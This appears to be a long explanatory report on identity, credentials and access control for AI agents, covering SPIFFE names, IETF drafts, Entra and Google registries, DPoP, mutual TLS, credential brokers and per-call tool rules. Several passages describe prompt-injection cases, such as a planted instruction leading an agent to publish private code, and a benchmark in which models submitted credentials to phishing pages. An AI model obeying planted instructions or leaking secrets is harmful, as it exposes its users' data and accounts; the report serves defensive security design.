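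NGAC can also change what it permits as work proceeds. A prohibition blocks operations, and it can apply to one running program without affecting the user behind it. An obligation changes the graph when a particular event occurs. An administrator can use the two together to stop a program from posting in public repositories once it has read a customer record. This covers some of the sequences that Sandhu and colleagues left out of RBAC, but only those the administrator anticipated.

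All of these methods can base permissions on much more than a job title, but they still require someone to know in advance which facts should decide a request. For a task like "fix the build," those facts are often not known in advance.

### Roles as an outer limit

A good reason to keep roles is that people can read them. An auditor who wants to know the most the assistant could do with its own account can look up its role and find 20 permissions. Sandhu and colleagues describe administration and review as a major purpose of RBAC. They contrast roles with groups in Unix, where finding out what a group may do generally means searching the whole file system. The standard that Ferraiolo and colleagues proposed requires software to list each role's users and each user's roles. It makes listing a role's permissions optional, so a company that wants to audit its agents this way should check that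 its software can list them.

Attribute rules are harder to audit because finding out who can read a file may require evaluating the rules for every user in every relevant situation.

A company can use a role as the outer limit on an agent's permissions and make a narrower grant for each task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a scheme like this, called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more as it works, up to an "envelope" set by its owner. In their worked example, the baseline lets a coding agent read issues in two repositories, and the envelope lets it read and write code in 50. The organisation separately forbids some operations, such as deleting a repository. Parkinson and colleagues have simulated this example but have not tested the scheme on working agents.

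To set an outer limit, the company only has to decide what the assistant should never do in any of its tasks, which is much easier than predicting how it will repair a build. The company might rule out deleting repositories, reading the payroll and changing other people's permissions. If the assistant tried to follow a planted instruction to delete a repository, the access check would block it, unless the assistant could reach another credential that allowed the deletion.

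The limit doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions inside it, and it tends to grow. In their NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo say broad role-based access persists partly because of "entitlements creep", the gradual build-up of permissions, and they expect agents to make the problem worse. When the assistant fails because it lacks a permission, the quickest fix is to add that permission to its role. The next task may not need it, but the permission stays until somebody remembers to remove it.

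## What does an agent's identity consist of?

An administrator who gives Alice's assistant a role, or a narrower grant for one task, has to attach it to a name. Months later, somebody reading the log may need to get from that name to the software that acted and to a person who can explain it. A name alone isn't enough for that. The assistant's full identity might look like this:

| Part | For Alice's assistant | Use |
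|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | "agent-4417" | Permissions and log entries can refer to this agent and no other |
| Key bound to the identifier | A private key that only the assistant's program can use | Another program can't simply claim the name |
| Accountable owner | Alice's manager | Somebody can explain the agent and decide whether to keep it |
| Stated purpose | "Maintain the web team's repositories" | A reviewer can judge whether its permissions make sense |
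| Model, version and tools | The model's version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of tools | An investigator can find out what was running |
| Expiry date | 31 March, unless the manager renews it | Forgotten agents stop working |

Only some of this belongs in the credential that the assistant presents to other systems. Those systems treat the facts in a credential as true until it expires, but a service's owner, roles and access policy may change before then. If the assistant's credential named Alice's manager and the manager resigned at noon, every server that read it afterward would get the wrong name until the credential expired. SPIFFE, the naming standard behind Google's agent identities, therefore advises leaving out any fact that might change too soon. The owner, the purpose and the list of tools fit better in a registry, a central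 list of agents that the company can correct at once.

Software can do little with an agent's stated purpose. A server can check a key, but it can't easily check whether deleting an old branch of code counts as maintenance. The stated purpose is also broader than the agent's current task, which Kasselman and colleagues call its "mission" and expect each request to include. The stated purpose mainly helps the person who reviews the agent once or twice a year.

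The expiry date in the table applies to the agent and is separate from the expiry dates of its credentials. Google Cloud issues each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours but renews it automatically, so an agent could keep running for years after everyone had forgotten it. Requiring a person to extend the agent's own expiry date would force someone to decide whether the company still needs the agent.

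### Reading one identifier

If Alice's company ran the assistant on Google's cloud, its SPIFFE identifier might look like this, in the format that Google Cloud documents:

`spiffe://agents.global.org-555500001111.system.id.goog/resources/aiplatform/projects/4400012345/locations/us-central1/reasoningEngines/agent-4417`

It looks like a web address, but no web page is behind it.

- `spiffe` indicates the format.
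- `agents.global.org-555500001111.system.id.goog` is the trust domain, which here belongs to Alice's company. An authority in that domain vouches for every name in it.
- `resources/aiplatform` is the Google service that hosts the agent.
- `projects/4400012345/locations/us-central1` gives the company's project and the region where the agent runs.
- `reasoningEngines/agent-4417` is the hosted resource itself.

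Everything after the trust domain describes where the agent is in Google's cloud. The identifier doesn't include the model, the owner or the purpose. Another company could arrange the path differently, because SPIFFE lets the administrator decide what the path means. It can name a service, contain an account name from another system, or be a random string whose details are stored in a registry.

A readable path helps whoever reads the log, but people may also write access rules based on parts of it, such as "allow anything whose path contains *payments*". Reorganising the names then unintentionally changes who has access. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal to the IETF by an Anthropic employee that doesn't represent the company's position, would forbid such rules. Servers could compare only the whole identifier, which never changes or passes to another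 agent. In the proposal's sample token, the identifier ends in "7f3d9a2e", and a separate field holds the display name, "Support Triage Agent", so the agent can be renamed without affecting its permissions or history.

A SPIFFE credential contains the agent's identifier and a signature from the trust domain's authority. It usually also contains a public key, and the agent keeps the matching private key, which it uses to prove that the credential is its own. No central office assigns trust domains, so two companies could choose the same one. Neither company's agents could pass as the other's, because each authority signs with its own key and a credential from one company would fail the other's check. But the companies couldn't connect their systems until one of them renamed its trust domain.

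### What should the name refer to?

Suppose a company runs 20 agents on the same model. Five copies of each agent are running at any moment, and each copy completes ten tasks a day. An identifier could refer to the model, the deployed agent, one running copy or one task.

| The name refers to | Names needed | What a log entry reveals | Narrowest permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | Which model was involved | Whatever all 20 agents need between them |
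| The deployed agent | 20 | Which agent acted | Whatever that agent needs across all its tasks |
| One running copy | 100 at a time | Which copy acted | Whatever that copy's tasks need |
| One task | 1,000 new ones a day | Which request led to the action | Whatever that task needs |

Identifying an agent by its model is the worst choice. A coding assistant and a customer service agent running on the same model would have the same permissions, and no one could tell from a log entry which of them had acted.

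Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which should stay the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), which they build on, allows one identifier to cover several copies, because it defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". Sharing identifiers gives administrators a shorter list to review, but if one of five copies of an assistant deletes the wrong folder, you can't tell from the identifier alone which copy did it.

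If each copy had its own name, the company could cut off the faulty one and leave the other four working. But Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required* that most agent instances run for seconds or minutes, though some run for hours or days. Most of the names on a list of 100 would be out of date before a reviewer finished reading it.

An agent's identity is harder to establish when the agent starts helper agents. At the July 2026 meeting of the IETF's workload identity working group (WIMSE), Karthik Rampalli described helpers that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to the server to come from the parent. Another participant replied that existing OAuth mechanisms could prevent this sharing, but somebody still has to give each helper its own credential.

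Giving each task its own name provides the best audit trail and the narrowest permissions, but no administrator could write 1,000 grants a day. It makes more sense to name the deployed agent and put the copy and the task in separate fields. The administrator can then set an outer limit for each of the 20 agents, while software issues a narrower token for each task. Kasselman and colleagues already require log entries to include a transaction or request identifier, which would connect the assistant's deletion to what Alice asked for.

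Even 20 names may be more than companies manage in practice. Carleton observes that the person who creates an agent is usually not allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use, so people let all their agents share one key rather than wait for an administrator each time. Under Carleton's proposal, the customer's administrator would configure each service once to trust the agent platform. The service would then have to recognise agents it had never seen before and base their permissions on properties that the platform vouches for, such as the group "support-eng". Creating another name would take no work at the service, but the service would depend on the platform, since an agent that the platform put in the wrong group would get that group's access.

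Carleton puts groups and roles in the signed token, which seems to go against SPIFFE's advice about facts that change. The sample token lasts only five minutes, so a wrong entry in it soon expires, but an access token that the service issued based on it may last longer.

### A new model under the old name

Suppose Alice's assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a system prompt telling it to propose changes and wait for her approval. The company then switches it to Qwen3.5-397B to save money and rewrites the prompt so that it finishes tasks without interrupting her. The assistant's identifier, key, role and owner stay the same, so the hosting service cannot detect the change, and its access checks return the same results as before.

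The assistant may still act quite differently. In simulated tests by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B used high-privilege tools far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so whoever approved the role on Monday would have reason to review it.

The company could give the assistant a new name after every change, so that the old permissions no longer apply and somebody has to approve new ones. This seems sensible when the model changes, but it would be a nuisance when someone corrects a typo in the prompt. People who have to approve trivial changes every week may stop reading them. The assistant's history would also be scattered over dozens of names.

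A less disruptive method is to keep the name and log the configuration. The company can compute a fingerprint of the system prompt and tool list (a short code that changes whenever the text does) and save it with the model's version in each log entry. An investigator could then see that the deletions began on Tuesday, after the switch. The company would also have to keep the old prompts, because the fingerprint would show only that the prompt had changed, not whether the change mattered. If a vendor runs the model, the company can usually record only the version name that the vendor provides.

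The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't require logs to record an agent's model, prompt or owner. Each entry must include at least the agent, any user it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision and the time. It must also include any security assessment that influenced the decision, which might cover the agent's configuration.

They do describe a way to catch the change before it causes harm. When the agent needs a new credential, the issuing system can check the agent's software and configuration. If something has changed, it can refuse, or issue a credential with a shorter life or a different identifier. But because the check happens only at renewal, a change made just after a 24-hour certificate is issued could go unexamined for almost a day. In the June 2026 review that Bu quotes, Yaron Sheffer suggested attaching fresh evidence of the agent's condition to individual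 messages in high-risk cases.

Google Cloud derives an agent's identifier from its hosted resource, so the identifier is only loosely connected to the agent's behaviour. If a company deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same code and configuration, the replacement gets a new identifier because its resource is new. By the same logic, an agent that gets a different model without leaving its resource should keep its identifier, even though it may behave quite differently.

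### The IETF's layered model

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues arranges these parts in a model called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. In the July 2026 version, the model has six layers, from the bottom up:

1. **Identifier:** each agent has a unique name.
2. **Credentials:** a key ties the name to the agent.
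3. **Provisioning:** a system checks the agent, then issues and renews its credentials.
4. **Authentication:** the agent proves its identity to the model, tools and other services.
5. **Authorization:** those services decide what the agent may do.
6. **Monitoring, observability and remediation:** the company records what happens and reduces or removes access when something goes wrong.

Policy and compliance, meaning the rules and the checks on whether the company follows them, apply to every layer.

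Each layer relies on those below it. If a thief copies the assistant's key, the second layer has failed. The fourth layer will then accept the thief as the assistant, and the fifth will grant the thief the assistant's permissions, even if every layer above the second is working as designed.

AIMS is a list of necessary jobs, not a product. Lombardo, one of its six authors, argues that the industry has an "assembly gap" because the standards exist but nobody had explained how they fit together. It isn't clear that AIMS has closed the gap. According to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Sheffer supported the work but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't explain when an agent needs a workload credential, an OAuth token or both.

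According to the IETF notes from the July meeting, several people supported adopting the proposal and one opposed it because it "conflates definition". Another doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether a program with only an OAuth client name and a secret would count. The group adopted the proposal anyway, and its successor is draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the IETF's record.

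Adoption lets the working group take over the text and change it, but doesn't make it a standard. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), which the text uses for the second layer, was also still a draft on 30 October.

### Two working registries

Microsoft and Google both sell systems that give agents identities, but they differ on whether an agent needs a responsible person.

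| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Google Cloud Agent Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Where an identity comes from | An administrator, user or program creates it from a "blueprint" | Google assigns it when the customer deploys the agent |
| Required person | At least one sponsor | None |
| Other people on record | Owners and managers, both optional | None in the identity itself |
| When the responsible person leaves | Sponsorship passes to that person's manager | The company has to keep track |
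| When someone deletes the agent | An owner can restore it after a "soft" deletion | Its permissions remain as inactive entries |

A blueprint is a parent definition for many agents. Microsoft lets administrators manage permissions and disable access at the blueprint level, so a company that creates 50 coding assistants from one blueprint doesn't have to manage each separately.

In Microsoft's system, an agent's "owner" is a technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials, and can be another program. The "sponsor", rather than the owner, is the person accountable for the agent and decides whether the company still needs it. A "manager" can request access for the agent's user account but can't change or delete the agent.

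Microsoft requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor. If Alice creates one through an application and names nobody, she becomes the sponsor, unless she has an administrator role for agents. A program that creates agents on its own must name a person or a group. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. A group stays in place when one member leaves, but because its members share the responsibility, each may assume that somebody else is paying attention.

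A sponsor can disable or soft-delete an agent, but only an owner or administrator can reverse either step. Microsoft corrected its documentation on this point in September 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This division seems sensible, because a worried sponsor can act immediately without technical knowledge, and a mistake means only some lost work. While the agent is disabled, users can't reach it and Microsoft issues it no new tokens, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026).

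Google puts more emphasis on keeping an inventory. Its Agent Registry indexes every internal agent, tool and skill, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported in April 2026. A second Google Cloud product, Agent Identity, issues the credentials, and a third, Agent Gateway, enforces the rules when agents call tools. A company could use all three and still not know who is responsible for a particular agent, unless it records the owner itself.

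### When the owner leaves, or the agent does

Requiring a sponsor at creation doesn't guarantee that an agent will have an attentive one a year later. Suppose Alice's manager sponsors the assistant and then takes a job elsewhere. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, the sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager, but nobody is notified unless the company has set up lifecycle workflows. The agent keeps all its permissions, and the new sponsor may not know it exists.

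The workflows can email the manager and any other sponsors. Microsoft also lists the transfer itself as a workflow task that an administrator has to select, which seems inconsistent with an automatic transfer. A company should set up all three tasks and then test them with a real departure. It should also ask the new sponsor to confirm that the agent is still needed, since naming a sponsor is of little use if that person doesn't know the agent exists.

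Retiring the agent itself means ending its access, removing its permissions and keeping its record. Carleton would end access by having the platform stop signing tokens for the agent, which takes effect after a delay. If the platform's last token is valid for five minutes, and the agent uses it in the final second to get an access token valid for an hour, the agent can keep working for 65 minutes. Carleton also notes that services cannot yet learn that an identifier has been permanently retired, and that somebody has to take over any documents the agent owned.

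When a company deletes an agent, Google Cloud keeps the permissions that mention it until an administrator removes them. These permissions do no harm while no agent has that identifier, but they clutter the list that an auditor has to read. If a system reused identifiers, a new agent would inherit its predecessor's permissions, and old log entries would seem to be about the new agent. Carleton's rule against reassigning an identifier prevents both problems.

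A company needs to keep an agent's registry entry after it retires the agent. If an investigator finds "agent-4417" in a log six months after the agent was retired, and somebody has deleted its registry entry along with its key, the investigator can't find out who owned it or what its prompt was. In a review quoted by Bu, Sheffer asked the IETF authors to specify how long a registry should keep a retired agent's identifier. The July version from Kasselman and colleagues still covers only how credentials are issued and renewed, and it requires companies to keep audit logs for as long as their own security policy specifies.

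## How does an agent prove who it is without logging in?

The company can look up what "agent-4417" is in the registry, but the hosting service still needs proof that a request comes from that agent. People prove their identity by logging in, and the common login methods all depend on a person at some point.

A person can memorize a password, but an agent has to store it. One-time codes usually go to a separate device, such as a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Kim and colleagues list codes sent by email among the credentials that agents have to manage. If the agent can open the mailbox itself, the code adds little security, because anyone who takes over the agent gets both the password and the code.

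A passkey comes closest to suiting a program. It is a private key on Alice's device, which signs a challenge from the website after she unlocks it with a fingerprint or a PIN. Software can sign a challenge but can't supply the fingerprint, and the unlocking shows that Alice was there. Without that step, a passkey is just a key pair, like the strongest agent credentials. Fast Identity Online (FIDO), the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents a similar credential tied to a user, but this work is in its early phases, according to the NIST post by Fisher and Galluzzo.

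### Five credentials, from weakest to strongest

| Credential | What the agent sends | What the server checks | What a thief gains from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The key, with every request | Whether it knows the key | Everything the key allows, until somebody cancels it |
| Client secret | The secret, to the authorization server only | Whether it matches the one on file for this program | The ability to pose as the program when requesting tokens |
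| Bearer token | The token, with every request | Issuer, expiry date and scope | Whatever the token allows, until it expires |
| Token tied to a key (DPoP) | The token and a freshly signed proof | The token, the signature and whether their keys match | Almost nothing without the private key |
| Short-lived certificate with mutual TLS | The certificate, and a signature made while connecting | Who issued the certificate, and whether the agent holds its key | Nothing without the private key |

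An **API key** is a long random string that somebody copies from a service's settings page into the agent's configuration. The key proves only that the caller has it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't identify the caller. They also tend to give access to everything the service offers.

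A **client secret** is a program's own password for an OAuth authorization server. The assistant exchanges it there for access tokens, so fewer systems see it than would see an API key. A thief who copies it can get tokens for anything the assistant does on its own authority. To reach Alice's data, the thief would usually also need a credential issued after she approved access, such as a refresh token, which lets a program get new access tokens without asking her again.

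A client secret doesn't stay secret if every customer has a copy. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that programs on users' own machines, such as desktop assistants and code editors, can't reliably protect one. These programs use a method called PKCE instead. The program generates a random value, sends a scrambled version of it when the login starts, and reveals the original when it collects the token. This shows that the same program started the login and collected the token, but it doesn't identify the program.

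A **bearer token** works for whoever holds it, as an API key does, but it expires and has a stated scope. The agent has to show the token to every server that relies on it, so a dishonest server can keep it and use it elsewhere. The authorization server can prevent this by naming the one server that may accept each token, but *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) says that many deployments have found this too cumbersome.

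**DPoP** ties the token to a private key that the assistant never sends:

1. The assistant creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it signs a short statement, called a proof, and includes the public key.
2. The authorization server issues a token bound to that public key, typically by putting a fingerprint of the key inside the token.
3. For each request, the assistant signs a new proof. It covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
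4. The hosting service checks that the proof is recent and describes this request, and that the key that signed it is the one in the token.

A thief who has only the token fails at step 4. A thief who has also copied a proof can repeat the request it was made for during the seconds or minutes that the proof stays valid, unless the server keeps a list of the numbers it has already received. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the encrypted connection has to protect the body.

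DPoP can't stop an attacker who runs code inside the assistant, because that code can also request signatures. It could even sign proofs with future dates and copy them elsewhere to use later. Servers can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the server. But Fett and colleagues concede that the attacker can still make valid requests through the assistant while it is online.

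With **mutual TLS**, the assistant proves its identity while the connection is being set up. On an ordinary secure website, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the assistant presents one too and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The certificate isn't secret, and copying it alone doesn't let a thief pose as the assistant. A thief who also gets the private key can do so until the certificate expires.

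The same certificate can protect access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes a scheme in which the authorization server ties each token to a fingerprint of the certificate, and the resource server rejects the token if it arrives over a connection with any other certificate. A renewed certificate has a new fingerprint, so the assistant needs a new token as well.

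Whether mutual TLS is stronger than DPoP depends on the network. Mutual TLS protects the whole request, including the body. But many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of their servers. It ends the assistant's connection and opens another, so the server doesn't receive the assistant's certificate. For such networks, Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing individual requests. They describe one signature format that covers the body, which DPoP's signature doesn't.

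The ranking also holds only if the agent doesn't obtain the credential with a weaker one. For example, an assistant may use tokens that expire after an hour but get each one with a client secret that never expires. A thief who stole the secret could use it to get new tokens.

### How a program gets its first credential

If the assistant needed a password to fetch its certificate, the company would be back where it started, with a secret in a file. Automatic issue avoids this by relying on the platform that runs the assistant. The platform started the program, so it can say what is running and where. Suppose the company runs the assistant in its own cloud, with an issuing service that follows the SPIFFE standard. The process might go like this:

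1. An administrator registers a rule in advance: software with this fingerprint, running in this project, may have the identifier "agent-4417".
2. The platform starts the assistant, which has no credential yet.
3. The assistant contacts the issuing service. Instead of asking for a password, the service asks the platform which program is calling, what software it contains and where it runs.
4. If the answers match the rule, the service issues a certificate for "agent-4417" that lasts one hour, with a new private key to go with it.
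5. Well before the hour is up, the assistant asks for another certificate, and the service repeats the checks.
6. If the administrator has deleted the rule, or the software no longer matches it, the service refuses. The old certificate expires and nobody has to hunt for copies of it.

Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to each company. A low-risk agent might need only confirmation from the platform, while a riskier one might need evidence from a security chip in the machine. They add that automatic renewal removes the risk of an outage when a credential expires. It does prevent outages caused by forgotten renewal dates, but it also makes every agent depend on the issuing service. With one-hour certificates, a failure of that service lasting more than an hour would stop all the agents.

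The platform confirms which software is running, but that is little evidence of what the language model will do. Suppose two copies of the assistant start from identical files. One reads ordinary bug reports, while the other reads a report with a planted instruction and begins copying private code to a stranger's repository. Both copies still match the rule, so they each get a new certificate every hour. Stronger evidence from the hardware wouldn't change this, because the second copy is running the software the company approved.

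### A leak that nobody notices for 30 days

Suppose a debugging log records the assistant's credential, and somebody posts the log on a public site. The company finds the log there 30 days later. For simplicity, assume the credential was new when it leaked.

| What leaked | How long a thief could use it before the discovery | Situation on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year API key | 720 hours | It works for another 335 days unless somebody cancels it |
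| One-hour bearer token | 1 hour at most | It expired 719 hours ago |
| One-hour token tied to a key | No time, if the private key stayed with the assistant | It expired 719 hours ago |

After a leaked API key is found, somebody still has to cancel it and replace it in every program that shares it. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports that teams put this off because they fear breaking live systems. GitGuardian's report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found that more than 64% of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

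Deleting the key from the public page isn't enough either, since other people may have copied it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They found that secrets developers had removed from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

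The one-hour token cuts the thief's time by a factor of 720, but it may not cut the damage nearly as much, because a program can copy a whole repository in an hour. Short lifetimes help most when the thief finds the token late, for example in old logs, and much less when the thief is watching as the token appears.

Short-lived tokens also help less when the leak continues. If the log is still public and growing, the thief can take a new token from it every hour and have as much access as with the API key. Tying the tokens to a private key solves this problem too, unless the log also exposes that private key.

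### Keeping secrets away from the model

A planted instruction can make the language model reveal a secret, but a secret in the model's text also spreads without an attacker. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), a key that a user pastes into a chat may end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, error reports and code that the model writes. These systems are built to store and retrieve text, so removing the key from all of them afterwards is very difficult.

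This can happen even if nobody pastes the key. When an ordinary program prints its settings for debugging, the output goes to a screen or a log, but agent frameworks often pass printed output to the model so that it can check whether its command worked. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills and found 520 that leaked credentials, some of them by design. Of the 1,371 accidental weaknesses, 73.5% came from debugging messages of this kind.

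Models can also send secrets to places they shouldn't. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented account details and access to simulated websites, some of them phishing pages. In one setting, the user asked the agent to log in at a given address, and in another, only to sort an inbox. Every model submitted account details to phishing pages in both settings.

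All seven models were more cautious in the inbox setting, where they leaked less but also left more genuine requests undone. In the hardest test, a real task, such as a bill that was due, was hidden behind a phishing link, and the correct address was in the agent's records or an earlier email. The best model used the correct address without leaking anything in 27.7% of cases. When the user had asked for a login, giving the agent a list of correct addresses and an instruction to check it helped most models.

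Ordinary software can make that check more reliably than a model can. It can also hold the secret, which is the idea behind a credential broker or proxy. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, puts a small proxy next to each agent. Applied to Alice's assistant, it works like this:

1. The model's reply calls for the list of open issues.
2. The assistant sends that request to the proxy, with no key for the hosting service attached.
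3. The proxy checks that the destination is on its list and that the request is within set limits on size and frequency.
4. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer to the assistant.

An attacker who takes over the assistant can send requests through the proxy but can't obtain the key. If the model is tricked into sending a request to a phishing page, the proxy won't attach a credential because the page's address isn't on the proxy's list.

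Kenney and colleagues tested a broker of this type, which their own company sells, with 16 probes. A program in the sandbox fetched data from GitHub through the broker. The researchers found no key in the program's environment variables, in common credential files or in the request as the program had prepared it. The key also didn't appear in responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, or from an unrelated service. Sixteen probes by the seller can show that the design works as intended, but they can hardly show that nobody can get around it. The researchers didn't test redirects, for instance, where an approved site sends the request on to another address.

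One of their connections also failed, without leaking anything, because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request for that provider.

A broker doesn't narrow what the key allows. If the key can delete repositories, an attacker who controls the assistant can delete them too, for as long as the assistant runs. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats on a 25-point scale, before and after adding the broker. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

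The company also has to trust several new things:

- **The broker and whoever runs it.** It holds the keys of many agents, so one break-in could expose them all.
- **The wall between broker and agent.** If both run under Alice's account on her laptop, the assistant may be able to open the broker's files.
- **The broker's way of recognising its callers.** If it serves any program on the machine, a malicious one can use the assistant's access.
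- **The services on the list.** A service that repeats the key in an error message sends it straight back into the model's text, unless the broker removes it.

Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves a description of one operation and the keeper of the secrets carries out only that operation. This limits what a hijacked agent can do with the secret, but the user has to approve each operation.

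### How common are static keys?

The best-known figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by the security company Astrix. About 88% of open-source MCP servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived tokens that users create for themselves, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts.

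The Astrix study examined 5,200 repositories, though people usually describe it as a study of 5,200 servers. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server, so the percentages probably rest on fewer than 4,000. The study used a language model to read each project's README file, the introductory page for users, and did not inspect the code. The model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of the servers. Among the remaining servers that needed credentials, about 86% used static ones. Astrix sells a remedy, and it released a free tool with the study that fetches the secret from a vault when the server starts. This keeps the secret out of configuration files, but the running server still has it in an environment variable.

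Zhou and colleagues tested live servers instead. They found 7,973 remote MCP servers on the internet and recorded what each demanded of a visitor:

| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 8.5% and 30% figures for OAuth, seven months apart, measure different things, so they don't show that its use rose. Skverer looked at the credentials a server uses to reach the services behind it, while Zhou and colleagues looked at what an agent needs to reach the server. A server can require OAuth from agents and still use a permanent key to reach those services.

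Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, which makes the 40% with no check at all less alarming. But one of the sampled servers gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. A smaller audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found no OAuth on 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8%). In a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered anyone who connected a way to run system commands.

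OAuth is no guarantee either. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. They included only servers that let new programs register themselves automatically and that they could test from end to end, so the sample may not represent other OAuth servers.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different leaked keys and other secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them still worked.

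### Why developers still use keys

Developers probably use long-lived keys mainly for speed. The NIST post says that such a key is often the fastest way to get a first version of an agent running. The developer copies a string into a file and the agent works, whereas OAuth requires registering the program, handling a browser login and renewing tokens.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many tools ask for API keys because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth. Large vendors also allow long-lived keys. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that administrators can use one to connect three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot.

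Developers also copy the examples they find in instructions. Skverer recalls that almost all the first sample MCP servers used permanent keys or plain passwords. The project later corrected its samples, but by then thousands of developers had copied the originals. GitGuardian found popular setup guides that still include instructions to put keys directly into configuration files, and Kim and colleagues report that many agent frameworks steer developers towards unencrypted environment variables.

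If habit and convenience are the cause, changing the default should work better than warning people, and some evidence supports this. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compared servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts an OAuth login in front of every server without any work by the server's developer, with servers hosted elsewhere. It found that 35% of the servers hosted elsewhere let anyone in without a credential, compared with none on Smithery.

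## How narrowly can an agent's access to tools and data be set?

A short-lived token tied to a private key is of little use to a thief, but it doesn't limit what its rightful holder can do. Alice's assistant can prove its identity and still have far more access than her request requires. In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, the older "classic" token covers about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, while summarizing one repository's issues requires two.

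Suppose Alice can reach 50 repositories. If all 40 tools worked on every repository, the token would allow 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but writing the summary would require only two. The count is rough because a few tools don't act on a single repository, but it indicates how much access could be removed.

### The same grant at four widths

| How somebody writes the grant | What it allows | Combinations |
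|---|---|---|
| Broad OAuth scope | Every tool on every repository | 2,000 |
| Read-only token for one repository | The 24 tools that can't write, on one repository | 24 |
| Structured request | Listing and reading issues in one repository | 2 |
| Rule on a tool call's inputs | Listing and reading issues in one repository, open ones only | 2, with limited inputs |

The classic token's scope is a single word, "repo". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope like this allows so much because it names a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, but not details such as the amount and recipient. So the server can't tell which actions within the scope the user's task called for.

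GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which are limited to named repositories and operations. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a read-only token for one repository would have stopped a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. But Alice would have to create a new token when she moves on from the summary to the broken build, because the assistant then has to write code, and her next task may involve another repository and require yet another token. A GitHub App, a program registered with the service, can do this for her by obtaining tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

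An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests goes further. It lets a program describe the access it wants in separate fields instead of a scope name. The assistant's request might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "repository_issues",
  "identifier": "web-team/shop",
  "actions": ["list", "read"]
}
```

Alice's approval screen can then show the repository and the two operations, and the login server can put the same details in the token. However, the hosting service must first define the type and what each action means. If it hasn't, the assistant can only choose among the scopes the service offers.

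A company can write the narrowest kind of rule without any help from the service, by checking the inputs of each tool call before the call leaves the company's own systems:

`allow list_issues when repository = "web-team/shop" and state = "open"`

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that enforces rules of this kind. A rule can require an input to be an exact value, a number within a range or text that fits a pattern. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. Input rules matter most for tools that are harmless or disastrous depending on one value, such as the recipient of a message.

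Many agents have no such check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but don't authorise each call by default. Without that authorisation, an assistant allowed to send messages can send them to anyone.

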